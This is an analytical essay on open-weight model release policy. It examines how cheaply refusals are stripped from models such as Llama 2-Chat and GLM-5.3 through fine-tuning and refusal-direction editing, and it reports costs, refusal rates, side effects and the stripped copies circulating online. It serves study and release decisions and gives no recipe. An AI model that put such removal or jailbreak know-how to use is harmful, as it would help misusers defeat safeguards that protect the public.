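When customers cannot fine-tune closed models, findings about tampering are less useful for making those models safe, which weakens the argument for release. But open models also become almost the only ones on which outsiders can study tampering, which is a reason to release them.

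### The other layers around a closed model

Safety fine-tuning is only one of a closed service's protections. The company can also monitor accounts, keep the weights private, and run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this combination of protections defence in depth. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues thought that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models. It would not have protected the DeepSeek model, because anyone running a downloaded model can leave the filter out.

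An invented example shows how much the layers can matter. Suppose a hostile prompt gets past a model's safety training 40% of the time, and a classifier misses 5% of the harmful answers that result. If the two failures are independent, then

0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

so 2% of attempts succeed against the closed service, compared with 40% against the same model running on somebody's own computer. A determined attacker will look for prompts that defeat both layers at once, so the real figure for the service would probably be higher than 2%. Even so, the developer could halve it by improving the classifier without touching the safety training.

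This also means that a test of a closed service measures more than its safety fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter on Claude's website partly explained their low success rate there. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,200 harmful requests to nine models. Three commercial models gave unsafe answers 2.5% to 4.3% of the time, compared with 10.8% to 21.8% for small Qwen and Llama chat models. The commercial models may have had better safety training, but they are also more capable and may have had filters, and the test cannot separate these causes. The same problem affects Davies's estimate that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

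A company can also withdraw a closed model, which is impossible once the weights are public. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the model was available again worldwide on July 1, with the jailbreak fixed.

Research on safety training still matters for closed models, because a model that refuses harmful requests leaves less for the filters to catch. But if a model's refusals are easy to break, that does not necessarily mean the whole service is easy to break.

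### What limits the inference

Many researchers still work on a few small, old models. *Snare* (February 2026), a defence against hostile prompts, used Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B, both from 2023. *AnchorRep* (September 2026) used Mistral-7B as its baseline. Such models need little computing power, and using them makes it easy to compare results with earlier papers.

Much of the research uses models that are years behind the frontier, although newer, more capable open models are available. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers could therefore use such models as stand-ins for the frontier, at least in cybersecurity. However, very large models are expensive to experiment on. FAR.AI planned to fine-tune the full R1, but the two open models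 in *Jailbreak-Tuning* had 8 billion weights each.

Secrecy about training data also makes it hard to tell why one chat model is more robust than another. The cause could be the safety examples, the pretraining text, the size of the model or the order of the training stages. For this reason, Qi, Zeng and colleagues could not establish why Llama 2's refusals weakened more on some topics than on others. With the weights, researchers can intervene on the finished model and see what changes, but they cannot find out which part of the training produced its behavior.

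Some effects also change direction from one model to the next. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues compared two sets of harmless text as part of their training data. One set generally made GPT-4o Mini more harmful than the other did, but the order reversed for GPT-4o, which comes from the same company, and for two Gemini models. They also found that adding an innocuous phrase to the training examples raised GPT-4o's harmfulness score from about 0.35 to 0.7 or more, but had no consistent effect on Llama and Qwen. The effect of defences also varies by model. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, TAR helped one of three models slightly and the other two not at all.

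Fine-tuning on harmful examples has removed refusals in many model families, both open and closed, and it is reasonable to expect the same of future models. Findings about which data does the most damage, or which defence helps, need checking on each new family before anyone relies on them.

### Projects that publish everything

A few projects publish the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. The best known is OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on its second generation, argues that final weights alone are "not sufficient" for many kinds of research on how models behave.

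Latif and colleagues tracked safety through training by testing twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion weights and all descended from one base model. The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch reasons first. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of final answers that an automated judge marked unsafe on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

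| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as its earlier checkpoint. DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both branches. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning then reversed only part of that rise in the Instruct branch, but in the Think branch it brought the rate below its level before DPO. Someone with only the base and final models would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss of safety in between. These results are useful for training, since the project's developers could have stopped at a safer point or added safety examples later.

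Five other checkpoints had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, each with a different objective. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the one trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks, a higher rate than the base model's. So knowing only that a model was trained with reinforcement learning is almost no help in predicting whether it will be safe.

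Even these comparisons do not identify a cause. The Instruct and Think branches differ in both data and objectives, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the Think branch's higher rates to reasoning. Because OLMo's data is public, another team could test this by retraining one branch with a single change, which no one can do with Llama or Qwen. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used the same checkpoints for a different question. It compared 26 models, many of them from OLMo, at four stages of training to see how safety training suppresses cultural knowledge.

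The OLMo team acknowledges that fully open models perform worse than the best models, which limits how far results from them apply to the frontier. Fully open models still weaken the usual argument for release, because researchers can learn more about causes from a modest model with all its checkpoints than from the final weights of a far more capable and more dangerous one.

### What one more release would teach

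People who argue that releases have diminishing returns accept that the early ones were valuable. Experiments on Llama 2 showed that safety training is easy to remove, and experiments on later models confirmed it. If researchers already know what will happen to the next model, releasing it adds little knowledge, while the risk grows with the model's abilities.

A rough calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models, and every one became highly harmful. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting repeated trials, says that after n failures in n trials the chance of another failure is

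(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 21 failures, the estimated chance that the next test also ends in failure is 22/23, or about 96%. One more test would therefore provide about a quarter of a bit of information on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The true chance is less certain than this because several of the 21 were versions of the same Llama model and do not count as separate evidence.

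The formula also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which defenders of release can dispute. Developers have changed their training methods, models have grown, and many now reason at length before answering. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues found that several newer closed models were more vulnerable to fine-tuning than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was more vulnerable than 1.5 Flash. Old results may therefore understate the weakness of new models.

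The effect of reasoning on safety is the best example of something researchers could not have learned from earlier releases. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights, so comparing the two modes rules out differences in training. Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers with reasoning switched on at all four sizes tested. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion weights, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, with 8 billion, which could be chance. When they also counted harmful content in the reasoning itself, the increases were 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points and clear at every size. Outsiders could not have made that second count on most closed models, because commercial services usually hide the reasoning.

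The team also tried to repair VibeThinker-3B, a newly released reasoning model. After further training on 30 prompts, its share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and its accuracy on a mathematics test barely changed. The team did only one training run and used the same AI model to supply the training scores and judge the results, so the result needs to be replicated.

These findings add to what is known, but they answer only part of the diminishing-returns argument. The Qwen3 comparison used plain requests, not tampering, and models small enough to run on one good graphics card. It supports testing each new type of model, but a developer could allow that by publishing a small version, so it gives little reason to publish the largest. The question that matters most for misuse is whether someone who has the weights can remove the refusals, and this has been possible with newer models,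 as it was with Llama 2. Learning that removal costs $50 instead of $200 would change few decisions about release.

Researchers will probably learn more from a new release if its developer has changed something that earlier releases had in common. A large model trained without dangerous biology texts would be informative, because nobody yet knows whether the results from small models trained on filtered data hold at that scale. A company's own safety-tuned model would also be informative if it came with checkpoints from each stage of its training. Another chat model with ordinary refusals, released only as final weights, would mostly let researchers confirm what they already expect.

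## How cheaply released safety training is removed

Researchers testing another ordinary chat model would most expect to confirm that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its refusals. In 2023, a few months after Meta published Llama 2, two papers estimated the cost of doing this. Anthropic estimated it again in September 2026 for a far more capable model.

### Llama 2-Chat in 2023

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 and reported that the model kept its general abilities. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same for all three published sizes of Llama 2-Chat and for Mistral's open model Mixtral. They used one GPU and again spent less than $200, not counting their own time.

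The largest Llama 2-Chat model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) before the change and 5 (0.6%) afterwards. When the team added 103 requests to infringe copyright, the altered model refused 1.9% of all 886. A program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, a person read every answer, and the team reported whichever count was higher. The altered model scored 63% on a test of general knowledge and 83% on a test of everyday reasoning, each one point above the original.

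Since the model lost no measured ability, $200 is a fair upper bound on its removal cost as defined earlier. However, that definition counts harmful compliance, and a model can answer without refusing and still not give the user what they asked for. In one published sample, the altered model was asked for a newspaper article claiming that smoking carries no real health risks. It wrote the article and invented a study for it, but then warned that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease.

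The two papers share three authors, so they are not independent. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already undone the safety training of the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, and Lermen and colleagues cite another team that got similar results on smaller models.

Lermen and colleagues also noted that Meta's paper described its safety training and red teaming in detail but did not discuss attackers deliberately fine-tuning the model. They advised developers to evaluate this risk before deciding whether to release a model, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

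### Publishing the price without the recipe

Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered weights so that nobody could misuse the model directly. They also withheld the training data and exact methods so that nobody could easily make another. They did offer to share their set of harmful requests.

Withholding the altered model was cautious, since the researchers also wrote that the scope for misusing current models was limited. But it was consistent with their warning to developers that nobody can recall published weights, which would have applied to their own altered model too.

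The team published its results without the data and settings an attacker would need, which shows that the two can be separated. A developer or government deciding about a release needs to know the price of removing the safety training, the refusal rates and whether the model's abilities survive, and the published results provided most of this information.

Nobody could download the altered model and check the figures, as Qi, Wei and colleagues later did with the hardened models. Other researchers could only run their own versions of the experiment, which tests the general conclusion but not the reported figures.

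Withholding the details probably did not protect the public for long, because other teams were working on the same problem and anyone could get the original weights. People who want a model without its safety training can now usually download one instead of making it themselves. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that altered versions of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

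### GLM-5.3 in 2026

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic's security researchers then found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

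The 100% figure was for a version of the model with its refusals removed. According to Vonk's account of the analysis, making that version took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. The account also says that Anthropic estimated 600 GPU hours, or $1,200, for a team that had done this before. Both estimates work out to $2 per GPU hour and don't appear to include wages.

The unaltered model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that after its safety training was removed, it refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of requests in three standard sets. Vonk reports no drop in performance on science questions, and Blanco reports almost no loss of abilities.

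Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it does not publish the weights of its own models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk, who often argues for running models on one's own machine, points out this conflict of interest and notes that the analysis ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. He still accepts the measurements, with good reason. Other people also removed the model's refusals, and because its weights are open, anyone with a few thousand dollars can check Anthropic's claims about its rival.

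The comparison with Anthropic's own models does not show how well Claude's safety training would survive if somebody stole the weights. Fasano and colleagues write that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. But according to Vonk, customers cannot try two of the three techniques on Claude, because one requires the weights and Anthropic's API does not permit the other.

GLM-5.3 is also not a demanding test of removal. The stronger of the two techniques that did not change the weights already made the model comply 92% of the time, so little resistance was left to remove. Removing safety training from a model that refuses more firmly might cost more.

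### The cost of removal, training and running

Z.AI's spending on GLM-5.3 is not public, but the older Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough comparison. Alderson (2026), in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, cites a reported training cost of just under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. The $4,400 Anthropic spent on removing the refusals is about 0.07% of that, and the $1,200 estimate is about 0.02%. Alderson also writes of developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model. A training cost of $100 million would be about 23,000 times what Anthropic spent.

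Removal is also cheap compared with running a large model. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, according to Vonk. Tom's Hardware reports that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, has about 744 billion weights and needs a cluster of business-grade GPUs or a workstation with a great deal of memory. If somebody rented 16 GPUs at $2 an hour each, the bill would be $32 an hour and would pass $4,400 in less than six days. For a group that intends to use the model for months, removing the safety training would add little to the total cost.

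For a single task, removing the safety training can cost more than the task itself. One of Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Vonk reports that this took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. Someone with only one such task might not want to spend $1,200 on removing the safety training first.

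Only one person has to pay to remove a released model's safety training. Removal is paid for once, as Alderson says of training, whereas the cost of running a model grows with use. After somebody posts a copy without the safety training, others can download it. The published prices for removal therefore matter most in the first days after a release, and for models whose safety training nobody has yet removed.

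### Why removing a behaviour costs less than creating an ability

A chat model that refuses to explain how to break into a computer usually still has the knowledge needed to answer. It learned that information in pretraining, and safety training taught it when to withhold it. Someone removing the refusals has to change only what the model learned in safety training.

Meta's figures for Llama 2 give a sense of the difference in scale. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, so the million or so choices by Meta's annotators conveyed at most about a million bits, as much as a small photograph. If each of the 2 trillion word fragments in pretraining taught the model only a hundredth of a bit (an invented figure, and probably a low one), the total would be

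2,000,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000,000,000 bits

or 20,000 times as much. The comparison leaves out the example answers that people wrote for Meta, but there were only 27,540 of those.

Mechanistic studies found that refusals in Llama 2 depended on the first few words of an answer and a few per cent of the weights. An attacker therefore only has to change whether the model refuses, rather than reverse everything Meta did. The model can then use the abilities that the developer paid for. In GLM-5.3, these included finding security flaws, which Z.AI had specifically trained the model to do, according to Axios.

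By the same reasoning, restoring refusals should take little effort. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a way to do this for models that lost refusals when they were trained for a particular field, such as law or medicine. The method would help a business that had weakened its model's refusals by accident, but an attacker would have no reason to use it.

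Safety training need not always be this easy to remove. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found that models that behave identically can differ in how quickly training changes them, so the amount of information behind a behaviour does not determine how much training it takes to alter it. Developers might find a way to tie refusals to abilities the attacker wants to keep, though attempts to do this in hardened models have had no lasting success so far. Developers can also filter the pretraining data, which forces the attacker to train a missing ability into the model instead of uncovering one it already has.

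### Whether removal is getting harder

The price of removing safety training rose from under $200 in 2023 to somewhere between $1,200 and $4,400 in 2026, but the 2026 model was also much larger. The table shows each price divided by the model's number of weights, assuming that GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2.

| Model | Reported cost | Cost per billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B (2023) | under $200 | under $15.40 |
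| Llama 2-Chat 70B (2023) | under $200 | under $2.90 |
| GLM-5.3, Anthropic's first attempt (2026) | about $4,400 | about $5.90 |
| GLM-5.3, estimate for an experienced team (2026) | about $1,200 | about $1.60 |

These numbers provide no evidence that three years of work on safety training made it more expensive to remove from a model of a given size, but there are too few of them to establish a trend. Each is also an upper bound, the teams worked in different ways, and Anthropic's larger figure includes anything wasted on a first attempt.

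*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) made a controlled comparison of five newer open models with their predecessors and found that removing refusals by editing the weights had not become uniformly harder. Greater size does not protect a model either, at least among small models. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper on a defence, reports that Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72% to 79% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, and that the safety training of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights failed in the same way.

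Developers have had little reason to compete on how much it costs to remove their models' safety training. Few report how their models behave after tampering, as Casper and colleagues found, so a company that doubled the removal cost would get no visible credit for it. The cost might rise if buyers or regulators began to ask for the figure, but it would have to rise a great deal to matter to a criminal group that can already afford to run the model.

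### Unintended changes

A model stripped of its refusals can differ from the original in other ways too. An experiment from July 2026 tested this with a task that no model refuses, predicting each week whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. It compared a Gemma and a Qwen model with versions whose refusals the same person had removed. The models ran with identical prompts and software and made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks.

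Both stripped models were more optimistic than the originals, predicting "up" more often by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 points for Qwen. Both also justified their predictions at greater length and used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise themselves. Stated confidence fell for Gemma and rose for Qwen. None of the models, stripped or original, showed any real skill at picking shares.

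The rise in optimism is the most reliable of these results because the experimenters had specified it in advance as the outcome to test, while they found the others by exploring the data. One person made both versions with safety training removed, so the side effects may come from that person's method rather than from removal in general.

Such changes would not violate the condition that a tampered model must keep 90% of its abilities, because a model can score as well as before on general knowledge and still give more reckless advice. This matters to people who download an "uncensored" model for innocent reasons, perhaps because the original refused to discuss crime fiction, and then let it make decisions for them.

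Removing safety training can also complicate safety research. Researchers measure a safety gap by comparing a model with its safeguards to the same model without them, and a stripped copy is the obvious choice for the second. If stripping also makes the model more confident or less careful, part of the measured gap comes from those side effects. For a cyberattack, where the model has to detect its own mistakes over many steps, they could make the measured gap too large or too small.

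### From compliance to harm

The experiments leave little doubt that refusals don't stop someone who has the weights and can pay to run the model. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm follows, because a refusal rate measures only how often a model complies with requests.

According to Blanco, no code was run in Anthropic's simulated tests of the safeguards, so the 100% figure measures willingness rather than successful attacks. Removing refusals can make a model more willing without making it much more competent. In an experiment Young cites, it raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

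GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview in a separate test, which did measure success. It built complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because of such abilities. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models.

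The capabilities exposed by removing safety training are growing more dangerous, even if the price of removal stays the same. According to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading open models trail leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, they could reasonably say that the most serious risks lay with future models. Developers can no longer defend an open release on those grounds when the risk is cyberattacks.

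The predicted damage was still not visible by early October. On October 6, 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that there was little public evidence that anything had changed. Blanco, who reports his argument, found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert also wrote that, according to public information, most existing AI-assisted attacks used closed models.

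That is useful evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but a month or so is a short time. Victims may take longer than that to discover a break-in, and even then they may be unable to tell which model the attacker used. A company that runs a closed service can search its logs and publish what it finds, but an attacker running a private copy leaves no account records with a developer. Most publicly reported cases would therefore involve closed models even if criminals used open and closed models equally. Lambert acknowledges that he has much to learn about cybersecurity, and expects the true answer to take years.

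## What cheap removal implies for the decision to release

Cheap removal means that refusals will not stop a determined misuser, but the decision to release also depends on marginal risk. A simple formula for the harm that a release adds is

added harm = n × (s₁ − s₀) × d

where n is the number of people who attempt some crime with AI, s₁ is the chance that one of them succeeds with the released model, s₀ is the chance of success with the best alternative, and d is the damage from each success. Cheap removal means that the model's refusals do little to lower s₁, but it gives no information about s₀.

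In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people attempt a fraud that costs each victim $10,000. If the released model raises their chance of success from 4% to 5%, the release adds ten successful frauds and $100,000 of damage. If an older open model already gives them a 5% chance, the release adds nothing, however easily they can remove the new model's safety training. This calculation leaves out people who would attempt the fraud only because the new model makes it easy, and they would add to the harm.

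### What Meta's safety training was for

In 2023, "unRLHF", a post on the forum LessWrong, described cheaply removing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat. It called this a "failure mode" of releasing weights, because it "makes all the safety red-teaming in the world ineffective".

A commenter, cfoster0, thought this was unfair to Meta. In cfoster0's view, Meta wanted to give everyday users a model that behaved well by default and let technical users change it however they liked. Meta had also published the base model, which has no refusals, to make this easier. cfoster0 therefore thought the post had tested the chat model against an attack that Meta never designed it to withstand, and would have preferred a direct argument that developers should defend against that attack.

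The post's author replied that safety seemed to be one of Meta's main concerns, since Meta had described its safety training at length and held back the 34-billion-parameter model. cfoster0 answered that both facts were consistent with Meta being concerned about how its models behave by default. If Meta had been worried about people removing the refusals, cfoster0 argued, it would have tested whether removal was possible and would hardly have published a model without any refusals. The author said this made sense and that the post was meant to show non-technical readers the difference between the two concerns.

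The commenter was probably right about Meta's intentions, but those intentions don't settle whether the release did harm. In the other reply, which is more relevant to that question, the author wrote that it was "admittedly unsurprising" that people could train a base model to do anything, but that the results were arguably less helpful and less pleasant to talk to than a stripped chat model. If so, someone who strips the chat model to misuse it benefits from Meta's million human comparisons, which no fraudster would pay for. The evidence was thin, since the author was relying on only a handful of conversations and was still planning to collect ratings from other people.

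Newer models strengthen the author's case. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.AI said that GLM-5.3's cybersecurity abilities emerged during post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. If so, a base version of GLM-5.3 would lack some of the skills that most worry security researchers. For someone intent on misuse, the main advantage of a finished chat model over its base model in 2023 was better conversation, but now it can also include abilities that are hard to reproduce from the base model.

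### Four ways to release a model

A developer with a base model and a safety-tuned one can release either, both or neither. The table compares what three kinds of people get from each choice.

| Published | Ordinary user | Misuser | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A website or API that the developer monitors | Must get past the refusals and the monitoring | Prompts, and fine-tuning if the developer sells it |
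| Base model only | Nothing usable until somebody tunes it, perhaps without refusals | The knowledge from pretraining, with no refusals to remove | Can try out safety training, but not test the developer's own |
| Tuned model only | A working assistant that refuses harmful requests | A working assistant, after cheap removal | Can attack the developer's safety training, but not compare it with the base |
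| Both | A working assistant, and a base to adapt | Little more than from the tuned model alone | Can attack the safety training and see what it changed |

Once the tuned model is public, withholding the base model achieves little. Access to the base model would save a misuser only the small cost of removing the safety training. Without it, researchers couldn't make the comparison between base and tuned models that showed that safety training in Llama 2 and Gemma acted mostly on the first few words of an answer.

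Meta's choice to publish the tuned model alongside the base is harder to judge. Ordinary users gained a model that refuses harmful requests. This also protects people around them, because many would-be misusers are impulsive or unskilled and will give up when a chatbot declines. Skilled misusers gained whatever advantage a chat model stripped of its safety training has over what they could have built from the base. That advantage was probably small for Llama 2, but it would be larger for a model that learned after pretraining how to find security flaws.

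Publishing only the base model makes sense as a precaution if the later training adds dangerous skills. If that training adds only helpfulness and refusals, the developer would be withholding the refusals from people who would have kept them. In either case, how easily the refusals can be removed matters most when the developer is deciding whether to publish any model at all. For that decision, the developer needs to know what the model can do without its refusals.

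### Measuring abilities before and after removal

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a way to measure this. Their software strips a model and compares its dangerous abilities before and after. Ideally, testers would ask realistic dangerous questions and check the answers against those of experts, but the team knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They multiply two simpler measurements instead:

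effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of background knowledge that was also used to evaluate TAR. The software takes whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a model gets a score even if it would have refused to answer. Compliance is the share of open-ended harmful requests that the model carries out. The team wrote 283 new requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. The safety gap is accuracy times compliance after removal, minus accuracy times compliance before removal.

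Across Llama 3 chat models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safety training hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biological requests, although the 70-billion-weight model complied much more often than the others. After removal, the models complied with up to 95%.

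The table uses these round figures for the smallest and largest models. It assumes 5% compliance before removal and 95% after, so it shows the effect of accuracy alone.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Product before removal | Product after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Before their refusals are removed, the two models look almost equally safe. The measured products followed this pattern, staying below 0.05 for most of the original models and growing with model size after removal. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same trend in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

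The product probably exaggerates the danger from small models, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. The smallest Llama model scores only nine points above that and the largest scores 39 points above it, so real danger may grow faster with size than the safety gap does. The team acknowledge that the product could also overstate the danger at every size, because a model that knows the background may still do badly on an actual weapons question.

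The safety gap indicates how much a developer would underestimate a model's danger by testing it with its refusals intact, so a large gap does not necessarily mean a large risk. A model that never had refusals has a gap of zero and may be extremely dangerous. For the decision to release, the test result after the refusals are removed matters more, along with how it compares with results for models that misusers already have.

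### OpenAI's worst-case test

Removing a model's refusals gives it no new abilities, but a well-funded attacker could also train it to be more dangerous. OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Besides removing the model's refusals, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in hacking.

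The result was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and at most slightly better in biology than existing open models. The comparison with o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" risk level in its safety framework for both biology and cybersecurity. The comparison with other open models gave an estimate of s₁ − s₀, the quantity needed for a release decision.

The conclusion about gpt-oss has held up, and the release now adds even less to the total risk because misusers can download stronger models. But a developer cannot safely reuse the reasoning for a new model. The best closed models were not very dangerous then but are more dangerous now, so knowing that a new model is weaker than them is much less reassuring.

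In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The estimated lag of four to seven months comes from these two comparisons. A full attempt at the network attack cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

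The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might not succeed against a well-protected company. AISI also cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within a few months, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of attacks on Chrome. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that by December another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had equalled the newer Mythos 5 on the institute's latest simulated networks. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so its safety gap on this test was zero.

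Other tests show open models further behind. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of building working attacks, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the firm's best result for an open model, but still behind leading systems.

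Withholding an open model may delay misusers only for the few months until a rival publishes something similar, but defenders can use that time. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. The first developer to publish a model at a new level of ability ends that head start, so its release adds far more risk than the next one at the same level. A developer using OpenAI's method would detect this added risk if it compared its model with the open models of the day and also asked whether defenders were ready for the new model.

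### Stripped models in circulation

Many people have already removed the safety training from open models and shared the results. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models labelled by their uploaders as having no safeguards. That is only about 0.2% of the 3.27 million public model repositories counted on the site in November. The 6,500 figure counts uploads, which can include several copies of one model, and does not show who used them or for what.

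Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker found other models stripped of safety training from the same uploader still on the site, one with a claimed refusal rate of 7.5%. The makers of a different GLM-5.3 derivative say it produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

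Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone is a different matter. One advantage of publishing a safety-tuned model is that its refusals deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. That advantage is weaker now that these people can download a copy somebody else has stripped, if they have a computer that can run it.

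Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that removal merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same findings. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks. Nobody has published figures on who downloads these models, so the only support for Weidmann's claim about demand is his own statement.

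Some of the harm falls on the people who download uncensored models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five supposedly uncensored models that contained malware or instructions to fetch it. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by November 27. The number of infections may be much smaller, because two of the models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads and their maker didn't add the malware's trigger until November 26.

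### When published research helps misusers

Many of the stripped models were made with methods that build on published safety research. Andrew Arditi led the 2024 paper on the refusal direction, which others turned into a standard way of removing refusals. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker, who reports that Arditi wants a middle course between models that developers fully control and models with almost no limits. Researchers would study how to customise models without removing every safeguard.

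Other teams had already removed Llama 2-Chat's safety training the year before, but the paper probably gave people who wanted an unrestricted model a better one. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by further training, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse. When they used the method based on Arditi's finding, which needs no further training and takes less computing, the answers were almost as good as before.

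Outside research on open models led to a better understanding of refusals and some improved training methods, but it also helped people remove the safety training from later models. Advocates of release seldom count this harm, which belongs in the final weighing (premise 6). Misusers can apply a new removal method to every model already published, whereas developers can apply a new defence only to models they have yet to release.

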